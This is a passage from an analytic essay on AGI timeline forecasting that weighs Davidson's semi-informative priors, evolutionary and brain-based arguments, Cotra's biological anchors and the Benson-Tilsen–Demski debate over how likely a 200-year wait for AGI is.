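A field that grows at a steady rate has the same number of trials each year, and a faster-growing field has more. The number of American researchers grew by 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, so Davidson chooses a first-trial probability that leaves the forecast unchanged for a field growing at that rate. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year. At that rate, AI has as many trials in one year as a field growing at 4.3% has in two and a half, and the central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8%.

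In the third version, each trial is a 1% increase in the computing used to develop the largest AI system so far. To compare computing with research, Davidson uses an OpenAI finding that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total AI research roughly doubled in that period, so one doubling of research did about as much as five doublings of computing. Combining this comparison with estimates of the computing that brains and evolution used gives a central estimate of 15% by 2036.

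Both changes make AGI more likely soon, but they don't make a very long wait less likely, because rapid growth can't continue for 200 years. Suppose that the number of AI researchers grows by 11% a year until 2036 and by 4.3% a year until 2100, as Davidson assumed for his forecasts, and then stops growing. After that, each additional 1% of total research takes longer than the last. Counting researcher-years gives about a 75% chance of no AGI in the next 200 years, compared with 65% when counting calendar years. (This counts only human researchers. AI systems that did original research could keep the total growing long after the supply of people ran out.) If the field grew by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then held steady, a forecast made with this model in 1956 would give a 41% chance of still having no AGI after 1.2 million years. The version that counts computing power has no further trials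 once the largest system stops getting larger.

### Combining the versions

A forecaster who finds several versions plausible can give each a weight and average them. The weights are a *hyperprior*, a prior over priors, and they have to change as evidence comes in. Davidson illustrates this with a button. A fair coin flip has set the chance that each press makes a popping sound at either 80% or 1%. The first press makes no sound. The chance that the button is the 80% kind drops from 50% to 17%, because silence is much more likely from the 1% kind. Likewise, every year without AGI shifts weight away from the versions that made early AGI more likely. Someone who gave equal weight in 1956 to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 would by 2020 have had about 7% of the weight on 1/10 and 56% on 1/1000.

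The hyperprior can also include the possibility that AGI is impossible, and Davidson gives this an initial weight of 10% in the central case. Adding it to the calendar version at 1/300 raises the chance of 200 more years without AGI from 65% to 69%. The effect is small because 70 failures are nearly as probable if AGI is hard as if it is impossible, so the weight on impossibility has grown only to 12%.

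The central case otherwise gives equal initial weights to calendar years, researcher-years and computing. It gives a probability of AGI of about 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and about 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer from a research organisation that studies AI trends, reports that the same distribution reaches 10% in about 2044 and has a median after 2100. Davidson chose the weights by intuition and regards the low and high cases as quite extreme, because each combines several cautious or several aggressive inputs.

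These results date from 2021 and took into account only the failures up to 2020. Ruling out AGI until the end of 2025 as well lowers the central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%, mainly because five of the sixteen years have passed. The model deliberately leaves out how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving, which many people consider the most important evidence, so 4.6% is not a forecast for someone who follows the news. The model also can't distinguish between similar definitions of AGI, such as a threshold of 95% of paid work and one of 90%, because the judgements behind a figure such as 1/300 are much too rough.

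### Was there ever a first trial?

One reader, commenting on the copy of Epoch AI's explainer *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* on the forum LessWrong, called the whole model worthless. The reader argued that a technology's chance of success isn't constant from the first attempt. The earliest attempts have practically no chance, and success becomes almost inevitable once people have met the prerequisites. Thousands of ancient Greeks, for example, could have worked on the electric light bulb for centuries and got nowhere. On this view, there is no sensible way to choose which year counts as the first trial or to give that trial a probability of success.

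Another reader replied that much invention really is a lottery. Thomas Edison tested thousands of plant materials in his search for a filament, and carbonised cotton thread would have worked if he had tried it early on. The critic answered that this search was only the last stage of the light bulb's development. Edison's mass-produced bulb came nearly a century after the first experimental incandescent light, and other inventors had made dozens of working designs in between.

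The critic is right, and Davidson accepts, that a constant chance is unrealistic, since AGI was obviously likelier to appear in 1970 than in 1957. But the recluse doesn't know which stage research has reached, and this greatly reduces the difference between years. Davidson also builds versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements, either in any order or one after another. He keeps the chance of success in the first 100 years at 25%, as in the central case. The chance of AGI is then lower in the early years and higher later, but after about 50 years the annual chances are within a factor of two of the simple model's. The long-run results are also similar. The chance of no AGI in the next 200 years is 56% with two independent achievements in any order and about 50% with ten, compared with 65% in the simple model.

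The agreement disappears if someone claims to know how many achievements are still missing. Davidson supposes that there are three independent ones, none reached by 2020 after 64 years of effort, and applies Laplace's rule to each. The chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% to 0.8%, and the chance by 2120 from 61% to 22%. The reader's criticism therefore has more force for people who know something about what AI still lacks than for the recluse, who knows nothing about it.

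Another objection is that the list of 11 technologies contains only successes, because people remember DNA and the atomic bomb better than projects that failed. Taken at face value, the list's median of 75 years implies a first-trial probability of 1/76 and a 42% chance of 200 more years without AGI. Davidson acknowledges the bias, and the conservative figure of 1/300 is partly meant to correct for it, but the size of the correction is a judgement. Reviewers suggested adding ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold cheaply. A better test, which Davidson recommends as future work, would be to collect the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter and count how many were developed. Including the failures would lower the first-trial probability and make 200 more years without AGI even less surprising, but until someone runs that test, the size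 of the effect is less clear than its direction.

### Whether the inputs that matter are growing

Carl Shulman, who researches the future of AI, also starts from ignorance in arguing that AGI should be expected soon. In an interview quoted in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, he says that the computing power devoted to machine learning has been growing four times as fast as it did for most of AI's history. Nobody knows how much computing power AGI needs, but the world is moving through the possible amounts unusually quickly, so each year now has a higher chance than usual of reaching enough.

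Suppose a forecaster spreads 80% of the probability evenly over the next 20 tenfold increases in computing and keeps 20% for the chance that even those won't be enough. Each tenfold increase then gets 4%. With the same knowledge about intelligence, the forecaster would put the chance at 2% a year if computing grows tenfold every two years, but 0.5% a year if it grows tenfold every eight years.

The same numbers support only a limited conclusion about 2226, because growth at that pace has to slow down eventually. Spending on computing can't outgrow the economy that pays for it. If growth stopped after ten tenfold increases, the chance of building AGI within those twenty years would be 40%, and the remaining 60% chance of not having built it would barely fall however many years followed. Fast growth in inputs is therefore a strong reason to think AGI is more likely to arrive in the next 20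 years than in the 20 after them, but a much weaker reason to rule out a very long wait.

Benson-Tilsen replies that the argument works only if every necessary input is growing. He believes that AGI probably depends on significant new ideas about intelligence, and that these come from a few people doing deep, original thinking. That input has grown only a little. Many of the new researchers think along similar lines, and many spend their time scaling up, applying or varying existing ideas. When one insight depends on another, extra people can hardly speed up the sequence.

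His reply in effect uses original thought about intelligence as the trial. If the amount of that thought grows at the 4.3% typical of research in general, the calendar version is the right one and the chance of 200 more years is 65%. If it grows at half that rate, each year is worth half a trial and the chance rises to 77%. The weak point of the reply is that nobody has a count of original thoughts, though people can count chips and papers, so Benson-Tilsen's claim that they are scarce rests on his own reading of the field. The reply would also fail if AI systems began to supply the missing thought, since more computing would then mean more thinking. Shulman and Benson-Tilsen therefore disagree about what kind of work AGI still requires, and the recluse cannot decide between them.

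Judged on calendar time alone, 200 more years without AGI would be unremarkable. With one virtual success, a start in 1956 and any first-trial probability in Davidson's preferred range, it would carry at most about one bit of surprise. Anyone who would be astonished by it must be relying on something they know about AI. To lower the chance of 200 more years from 65% to 1%, that evidence would have to be about 180 times as probable if AGI is coming within two centuries as it would be otherwise. Even starting from Laplace's more optimistic 26%, it would have to be 35 times as probable.

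## What evolution and the brain show about the difficulty

Natural selection has already produced general intelligence once, without foresight, but Davidson's recluse hears only about failures. Anyone setting a prior should also consider how much that success reveals about the difficulty of repeating it.

### The evolutionary argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec compared AI researchers with the first aviators, who knew from birds, bats and insects that something heavier than air could fly. The philosopher David Chalmers put the argument in two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary mechanical means, and if evolution could do it, people probably can too before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, break the reasoning into smaller steps:

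1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. Since it did, human intelligence can't be extremely hard for an evolutionary process to reach.
3. What isn't extremely hard for evolution isn't extremely hard for engineers.
4. What isn't extremely hard for engineers, they will build before too long.

The third step is plausible because natural selection is an inefficient way to produce intelligence. A cleverer animal has more offspring only if the benefits of its cleverness outweigh the extra food and slower childhood it requires. Much of selection also acts on other traits, such as resistance to parasites, and lethal mutations keep recurring. Engineers can test for intelligence directly and abandon a design that has stopped improving.

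Evolution had advantages too, including hundreds of millions of years, enormous numbers of animals living in parallel, and a real physical environment that didn't need to be simulated. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the third step therefore needs support from outside the argument. Someone confident enough in engineers' ingenuity wouldn't need evolution as evidence. The fourth step also includes no date, so someone could accept all four steps and think that "before too long" means the year 2300.

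### If success were very rare

The second step has a serious flaw, although it looks the safest. It ignores an *observation selection effect*. Even if intelligence evolved on only one living planet in 10^1000, the inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced them. Every evolved civilisation makes this observation, however improbable its history, so the observation can't show that the history was probable.

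Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this selection effect. Take two hypotheses that seem equally likely at first: intelligence evolves on all of a thousand living planets, or on just one of them. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, a person reasons as if drawn at random from all the observers who exist. Under either hypothesis, every observer finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, so the odds stay even. The *self-indication assumption* adds that a person's own existence favours hypotheses with more observers. The odds then become a thousand to one that intelligence evolves easily.

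The second assumption would rescue the evolutionary argument almost by itself, but it leads to extreme conclusions from very little evidence. In the case of one planet in 10^1000, it would outweigh ordinary evidence that favoured rarity by a trillion trillion to one. Anyone who starts by giving any positive probability to the existence of infinitely many observers like them would also, under this assumption, become certain of it. A cautious reader should therefore check how much of the evolutionary argument holds without it.

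Because of selection effects, observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors however rarely it evolves. They aren't guaranteed to find it in other lineages, so its presence there is still evidence about how hard it is to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and ravens, whose lineage split from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools and deceive thieves about where they have hidden food. Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, may be as intelligent as the non-human great apes. The evolution of a crow's brain from a primitive nervous system was therefore probably not a freak event.

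This evidence doesn't cover the earliest or latest steps toward human-level intelligence. Nervous systems seem to have evolved only once, and the common ancestor may have had some obscure but essential feature. Eyes, for example, have evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins inherited from a shared ancestor. No second lineage has reached human-level intelligence, which would be strong evidence of difficulty if humans hadn't wiped out their closest relatives and occupied the niche. A crow's brain might also work in a way that evolution can't extend to human reasoning, just as programmers couldn't extend an old chess program to do a lawyer's work.

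Timing gives a further clue. The physicist Brandon Carter considered steps so improbable that each would, on average, take longer than the whole period in which Earth can support life. If intelligence needs *n* such steps in sequence, the chance of completing them within a time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. Among planets that succeed before their habitable period *T* ends, the share that have finished by time *t* is therefore

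(*t*/*T*)ⁿ

Intelligence appeared on Earth about 80% of the way through the habitable period, with roughly 1.1 billion years left. If evolving intelligence takes seven hard steps, each very unlikely to happen in the time available, then 0.8⁷, or 21%, of the planets where it evolves would have it that early. With 20 steps the share is 1%, and with 100 it is about one in five billion. So our history probably doesn't include dozens of hard steps. If it included seven, the chance that more than one occurred in the six million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees is under 1%.

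But the formula doesn't depend on how hard each step is, so a single step with odds of one in 10^1000 passes the test as easily as one that would normally take ten billion years. The record is therefore evidence against a long series of extremely unlikely steps, but much weaker evidence against one or two, and one of those could lie between apes and humans. Even so, a step that was extremely unlikely to evolve need not be extremely hard to engineer, because researchers can study billions of working brains instead of having to find a design by chance, as selection did.

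### The size of the problem in numbers

The brain also gives clues about how much computing power intelligence needs. Computation is usually measured in *FLOP*, arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point, and a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions between neurons, and each passes a signal 0.1 to 1 times per second on average. If reproducing the effect of one signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the whole brain corresponds to 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

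In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) compared four ways of estimating the answer and consulted more than 30 experts. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 is needed. The higher figure is close to a physical limit. Erasing one bit at body temperature uses at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, so the brain's 20 watts can power fewer than 10^22 erasures a second.

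Japan's K computer already ran at 10^16 FLOP/s when Shulman and Bostrom wrote their paper. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, computers fast enough to *run* a human-level mind have existed for well over a decade, but people lacked the program or the means of training one.

The genome limits how long the biological instructions can be. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or less than 800 megabytes. That is about one bit for every 16,000 synapses, too little to list the brain's connections one by one. The genome must instead encode rules for growth and learning, and much of the detail must come from experience. Those rules could still be complex, since Brooks's hundreds of algorithms would fit at a megabyte each. Even short instructions can be hard to find, just as guessing a random 20-character password could take longer than the age of the universe.

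Children learn from far less language than current AI models do. A 13-year-old has heard roughly 100 million words, while Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 100,000 times as much. This comparison overstates the child's efficiency, because children also learn by seeing, touching and experimenting, and their genome already carries the results of evolution. Still, it shows that a physical system can learn far more efficiently than present models do.

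### Turning biology into dates

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, combined estimates of this kind into a forecast of *transformative AI*, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford it. According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra didn't know which feature of biology was the right guide, so she weighted six of them, known as anchors.

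| Anchor | Assumption about the training needed | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much as a brain computes by age 32, with an allowance for less efficient engineering | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | A network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
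| Long horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | As much as all nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The last 10% of the weight covers the possibility that every anchor is much too low.

The *horizon* is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the system better or worse. A model that predicts the next word finds out at once, while one that runs a company may have to wait a year. The training computation for a brain-sized network is roughly

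*C* = *F* × *H* × *D*

where *F* is the computation needed to process one second of experience, *H* is the horizon in seconds, and *D* is the number of examples, which rises with the size of the network. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds and named this as the largest source of uncertainty.

The lifetime anchor shows how much judgement goes into these figures. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 32 years (about a billion seconds). Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher, partly because human designs are often less efficient than nature's. Some upward adjustment was clearly right, because Google trained PaLM in 2022 with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, more than the brain's unadjusted total, and PaLM was nowhere near AGI.

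Cotra projected three trends to turn estimates of the computation needed into dates. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years, until it had fallen a millionfold. After 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. Together with the anchors, these trends gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 and moved it to 2040 in 2022.

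### Do the anchors limit the method that people will use?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about advanced AI since the 1990s, thought the approach hopeless. He argued in 2021 that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to plot on a graph. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because everyone can see that brains and computers use energy differently. They also use computation differently, but we are less familiar with the details of that difference.

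In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second and expected strong AI by about 2010, when supercomputers would reach that speed. They did so on schedule, but AGI didn't follow, because nobody knew what to run on them.

Holden Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard and still finds the method useful. He reads it as estimating when one very expensive route to transformative AI will become affordable, by which time somebody will have built it by that route or a cheaper one. Cotra likewise wrote in her report that new methods would tend to bring the date forward, so her figures could serve as a soft upper limit. Yudkowsky replied that the limit holds only if the expensive route works, which he doubted. He suspected that the exact design of the GPT models, scaled up,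 would stall not far beyond GPT-3.

This reply matters most for judging whether the wait could be very long. Yudkowsky's other points imply that the anchors are too high, because people find methods that need less compute over time, which makes a 200-year delay less likely. The delay would have no limit only if the route failed altogether.

By February 2026 there was enough evidence for a partial verdict on Cotra's forecast, which the blogger Scott Alexander gives in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Cotra was right that progress would follow computing power fairly smoothly, and her estimates of spending and prices were close. Her large mistake was expecting algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of an image-recognition task that was already easy, so researchers had little left to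 gain, and she had acknowledged spending less time on this input than on any other.

*Effective compute*, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. GPT-3 used about 10^23 FLOP in 2020. Assuming steady growth, reaching the medium-horizon anchor of 3 × 10^34 from there takes about 21 years at the slower rate and 11 at the faster one. Davidson built a later version of the model in 2023, with a median of 2043. When John Crox put the measured rates into it, that date moved to 2030.

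The anchors mattered surprisingly little. Alexander reports that removing all of them except a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the result. He allows that this may have been luck, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* he passes on a reason to think so from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra had assumed that the algorithms of 2020 were a few hundred times less efficient than the brain, and Schneider-Joseph says she based this partly on comparisons between dialysis machines and kidneys, and between solar panels and leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so they couldn't have measured the state of AI in 2020. This supports Yudkowsky's complaint that we can't learn from biology how much people know.

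His own forecast also has a mixed record. He expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, either because existing methods would pay off early or because somebody would find better ones. Alexander credits him with the shorter timeline but sees no sign yet of a new paradigm. The nearest candidate is the discovery, around 2024, that models do much better when they reason at length before answering. He also suspected that GPT-3's original design would stall. Later models have gone far beyond GPT-3, but they don't cleanly test that suspicion because they use training methods the original design lacked.

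Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, find that the central estimates of models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s. The corrected date of 2030 is a model output, and nobody has yet seen whether AGI appears when effective compute reaches the anchor. Cotra's range ran from before 2031 to after 2100, yet one poorly known growth rate moved the median by about two decades, which suggests that even a forecast with a wide range can deserve limited confidence in its median.

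### How much of the 200-year tail remains

Brains make it very hard to believe that AGI is impossible. A human brain is a physical object weighing about 1.4 kilograms, and nobody has found a reason why only living tissue could produce general intelligence. But in the central calendar version of Davidson's model, ruling out impossibility lowers the chance of 200 more years without AGI only from 69% to 65%.

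Biology could reduce the tail much further if it offered a route that needed only time and money, and repeating evolution on computers seems the obvious candidate. Shulman and Bostrom count about 10^25 neurons alive in the world's animals at any moment. To simulate that many neurons through a billion years of evolution, and finish within a year, would take between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s, depending on how detailed the simulation is. A century of improvement in computing at the rate when they wrote wouldn't have been enough. Shortcuts would reduce the computation needed, but Shulman and Bostrom couldn't tell whether by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten.

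Cotra's spending and price limits lead to a similar conclusion. Training GPT-3 cost perhaps $5 million, and 1% of American GDP is now about $300 billion, or 60,000 times as much. With computation a million times cheaper than in 2020, the largest affordable run would be about 6 × 10^33 FLOP. That is enough for the lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors, somewhat short of the medium-horizon anchor, and more than ten million times too small for the evolution anchor. Two centuries of economic growth at 2% a year would multiply it by about 50. Better algorithms would have to close the rest of the gap, though the brute-force approach was supposed to make them unnecessary.

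In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees that enough computing power would eventually let people evolve an AGI, but he gives two reasons not to expect it soon. First, designing an artificial world in which evolution keeps producing anything interesting would take significant new ideas and a huge engineering effort. Second, he guesses that a first attempt would produce basically nothing, and that shortcuts to save computation would often cut off the developments that mattered.

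His other reason is that evolution takes a lot of *serial* time, because each generation has to live before the next can inherit from it. Adding computers allows more creatures to be simulated at once, but doesn't make the generations pass faster. Even if a processor running at three billion cycles a second could simulate a millisecond of life in every cycle, which is wildly optimistic, it would need more than 300 years to simulate a billion years of evolution. Shorter lives and better tests of fitness could greatly reduce that time, but Benson-Tilsen says finding such shortcuts would count as conceptual progress.

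Copying a human brain might require fewer ideas about intelligence than designing AGI from scratch. Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI would come substantially sooner if researchers could modify and recombine working emulations of human brains. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has 86 billion, around 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram doesn't by itself show how each connection behaves. Two centuries is a long time to work on those problems, so this route is a reason to lower the probability that AGI takes more than 200 more years. But it depends on advances in scanning and neuroscience, and we can't predict when those will come from estimates of the brain's FLOP/s.

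How far biology lowers the 65% therefore depends on how likely a reader thinks one of these expensive routes is to work and become affordable by 2226. A reader who gives that a 50% chance, and otherwise keeps the 65%, gets about a 33% chance of 200 more years without AGI, or 1.6 bits of surprise. With a 90% chance, the result is 6.5%, or 3.9 bits. The brain proves that a solution exists and roughly how much machinery it needs, but not how long people will take to find an affordable one.

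## How much is still missing, according to rival models of intelligence

The human brain has a design that produces general intelligence, and AI researchers have already found part of that design or of an equivalent one. They disagree about how large a part. *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* (2025) sorts the possibilities with a few questions. Are leading LLMs already generally intelligent? If not, can further work on LLMs make them so? If not, can LLMs at least take over the research that improves LLMs? Anyone who thinks LLMs are generally intelligent, or will become so, has little reason to expect a wait of 200 years. For everyone else, the date depends mainly on how long people take to find a better *paradigm*, or basic approach to building AI.

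### Several ideas, found one after another

Benson-Tilsen holds what he calls the conceptual view, that AGI depends on significant ideas, often found one after another. His examples in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* include search, probability distributions and gradient descent, which improves a system through many small adjustments that each reduce its error. He also thinks we don't have enough of these ideas yet, though he doesn't claim this very strongly. This is a separate claim, since someone could accept the conceptual view and think we already have enough.

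In his 2025 exchange with Demski, Benson-Tilsen set out his reasoning in steps:

1. General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.
2. Matter doesn't contain those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge.
3. We have no strong evidence that people have found all or most of the ideas.
4. We should therefore be fairly uninformed about when AGI will come, though the evidence favours somewhat earlier dates.
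5. An uninformed person should spread the probability over a long period.

In 2023 Benson-Tilsen gave AGI a 3–10% chance within 10 to 15 years and a 40–45% chance in the 45 years or so after that, with a median around 2075. He called these numbers little more than guesses. They imply that the yearly chance of AGI, if it hasn't been built yet, starts between 0.2% and 1% and later rises to between 1.2% and 1.5%. It rises because he thought some necessary ideas were missing in 2023, and the chance of success is low until people have found them. In Davidson's simple model, the yearly chance falls with every year of failure. Benson-Tilsen put about half of his probability after 2080, but he didn't say how much of it was after 2226.

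By 2025 Benson-Tilsen put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at about 0.5–1%. Davidson's recluse, using the central calendar version, would have said about 1.5%. Someone who was merely uninformed and leaned towards earlier dates wouldn't give a lower estimate than the recluse, so Benson-Tilsen must also be relying on specific reasons to think that present systems lack something. One is that a person with all the knowledge in an LLM could do far more with it than the LLM can.

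In *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?* (2026), Benson-Tilsen still says that confident short timelines make little sense. His example of one is a probability above 80% within 15 years, so someone who gave AGI a 60% chance by 2041 could agree with him. He has a stake in timelines being long, and people who sell AI have the opposite stake. He promotes reprogenetics, the use of reproductive technology to influence children's genes, partly as a way to raise human intelligence, and he acknowledges in the *FAQ* that it would be almost useless if AGI arrived within 15 years.

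### Arguments that nothing stands in the way

Benson-Tilsen compares building AGI to building a bridge, which holds weight because somebody worked out how to make it hold, not just because nothing prevents it. He is answering a claim he often hears, that researchers have removed something that blocked current systems from becoming AGI, and that AGI could therefore arrive at any time.

Daniel Kokotajlo led the writing of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly automates AI research. He pointed out that things that grow often do succeed unless something stops them. Farmers, for example, bred better animals for thousands of years without understanding genetics. Benson-Tilsen replied that breeders start with animals evolution has already made highly capable and only have to choose among them, while AI researchers have no comparable stock of working minds.

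That reply is weaker than it was, because an LLM trained on much of humanity's writing is at least a partial stock of human ways of thinking, and developers now improve it by selecting among its attempts at a problem. Benson-Tilsen objects that people write down their conclusions and leave out most of the thinking. Few mathematicians have described their false starts and abandoned combinations of ideas in any detail, and even they couldn't observe most of what their minds were doing. This is a good reason to doubt that imitating text is enough, but it is a weaker objection to training in which a model makes its own false starts and learns which lines of reasoning lead to correct answers.

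Another version of the argument, based on competition, is that so many people are trying to build AGI that somebody will succeed unless there is a very strong obstacle. Benson-Tilsen calls it an accounting mistake to conclude from this that we already have the necessary understanding, since that counts discoveries people have yet to make as if they had already made them. He is right about the next few years. Over two centuries, however, the argument only requires that people will eventually acquire the understanding, so it counts against a very long wait even if several ideas are missing now.

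People also tell Benson-Tilsen that AI "just needs" one more ingredient, such as memory, continual learning or self-play. He answers that most examples of a category are not its most powerful examples. Researchers can add something called "memory" to a model without giving it anything like human memory. In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself, which gives it unlimited data and harder games as it improves. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go this way. Creatures also competed with one another as human intelligence evolved, but Benson-Tilsen argues that competition in nature is much richer than a board game against oneself. His argument shows only that the added ingredient might not be enough, and doesn't establish whether the full version is two years away or two hundred.

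### Trial, error and faster research

Demski agrees that AGI needs further ideas, but expects them to be much easier to find. He argued that AI's writing had improved from roughly primary-school level in 2018 to graduate level in 2024, and that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped near human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that this would not be a coincidence, because the models learn from human writing. Demski conceded that this defeated the argument as he had put it.

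His better argument is that developers had twice changed how they trained LLMs, and that each change raised the limit on what the models could achieve:

- A model that only learns to predict text can at best match what people produce in large quantities.
- For ChatGPT, released in November 2022, OpenAI added training on people's judgements of which answers were better. People can often recognise a better answer than they could write, so the limit rose to the quality they can recognise.
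- In September 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models. These work through problems at length, and developers reinforce the reasoning that leads to answers a computer can confirm. The limit is then what a computer can check, which can be far beyond human ability.

Demski thinks that further changes could produce a system that draws every conclusion that follows from existing human knowledge, generalises from those conclusions, and repeats the process. He cites as early evidence an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained LLMs only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed computer function. The models could sometimes write the function's code, which they had never been shown. Benson-Tilsen thinks the models already had the relevant concepts and merely learned which one the examples referred to. Demski worries that people can always define creativity as whatever AI hasn't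 done yet. The experiment doesn't settle the disagreement, because a short function built from familiar operations is a weak test of whether a model can form a new concept.

Mateusz, an audience member at an earlier debate between the two, compared Demski's approach to whack-a-mole. Demski suggested a remedy for each weakness of LLMs that Benson-Tilsen named, but new weaknesses would keep appearing unless researchers understood where they came from. Demski answered that AI developers are playing "whack-a-mole with infinite retries". They can keep trying because a failed attempt to make a model more capable wastes only time and money, whereas a single mistake with a dangerous superintelligence could be fatal.

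Mateusz later replied that unlimited retries may guarantee success eventually, but that Demski had to defend a 60% chance by 2030. The exchange favours Demski if the question is about 2226, because researchers could make only a few attempts in five years at anything that takes a year to train, but a great many in two centuries.

Retries are useful only if researchers can tell which attempts brought them closer, and Benson-Tilsen makes a good point about why this is hard. Developers mostly test new ideas in small training runs, on tasks that are short and easy to score. Natural selection acted on whole lives, so a genetic change that helped a mind develop over 20 years could spread even if it did nothing useful in any five-minute period. A developer who ran a five-minute test would discard a similar idea. Developers may therefore run out of ideas that show results quickly and make much slower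 progress on the rest.

Demski also thinks AI needn't be very creative to speed up the search. He believes putting ideas into practice has been a huge bottleneck in AI research. A professor's vision of how a mind fits together might take generations of graduate students 30 years to build, and AI that programs well could reduce that to weeks. It could also combine the best ideas from thousands of papers into one system, which nobody has ever done. Benson-Tilsen agrees this would help but doubts it would more than double the speed of the research that matters. He says most researchers never have even one idea of the kind that's needed, and the AI companies aren't working on such ideas.

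The disagreement is partly about one quantity. Let *s* be the share of research time that goes into implementing and testing ideas, and suppose AI makes that part *k* times as fast. The research as a whole then becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If implementation takes half of research time, making it instantaneous would at most double the speed of research. If it takes 90%, research could become up to ten times as fast. Benson-Tilsen's limit of about two would therefore hold if researchers spend at least half their time thinking, and Demski's example would hold if they spend nearly all of it building. Neither measured how researchers divide their time. The formula also assumes that AI contributes nothing to the thinking, which becomes less plausible as models improve.

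### Why Demski lowered his estimate

During the exchange, Demski lowered his probability that superintelligence would arrive by about 2030 from 50–60% to around 30%. He defined superintelligence as AI that can do almost anything better than humans, so his probability of AGI as defined here was presumably higher.

He lowered the figure after working through, year by year, what would have to happen. Developers had made a major change to training about once every two years, so at that rate they would make only one or two more before AI research assistants started to speed up the work substantially. Either those changes would have to be enough to produce assistants capable of major innovation, or larger training runs alone would have to do so before the money for further growth ran out, perhaps around 2028.

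The computing power of the biggest training systems was growing about 3.55-fold a year, which would make it 568 times as great by mid-2030. Demski gave that growth alone at most a 10% chance of producing superintelligence by then, so at least 20 of his 30 percentage points depended on new methods or automated research.

If superintelligence hadn't arrived by 2030, Demski expected the annual chance to fall sharply, because spending couldn't keep multiplying and the failure would be evidence against present methods. The other 70% of his probability therefore isn't concentrated in the early 2030s, and a good part of it could lie decades away. He also admitted that his median depended on whom he had talked to last. It was decades away after he talked to Benson-Tilsen and less than ten years away after he talked to Kokotajlo. His median moves so easily that neither the 60% nor the 30% should be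 treated as precise.

In 2026, several forecasters who expect AI to automate AI research moved their forecasts earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and his colleagues define this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives just under a 30% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, up from about 15%. The gains behind that change were strongest in software work that a computer can easily check and that needs few new ideas. They are good evidence for Demski's claim that implementation will become easy, but weaker evidence that AI will supply the ideas Benson-Tilsen thinks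 are missing.

### How well the five steps hold up

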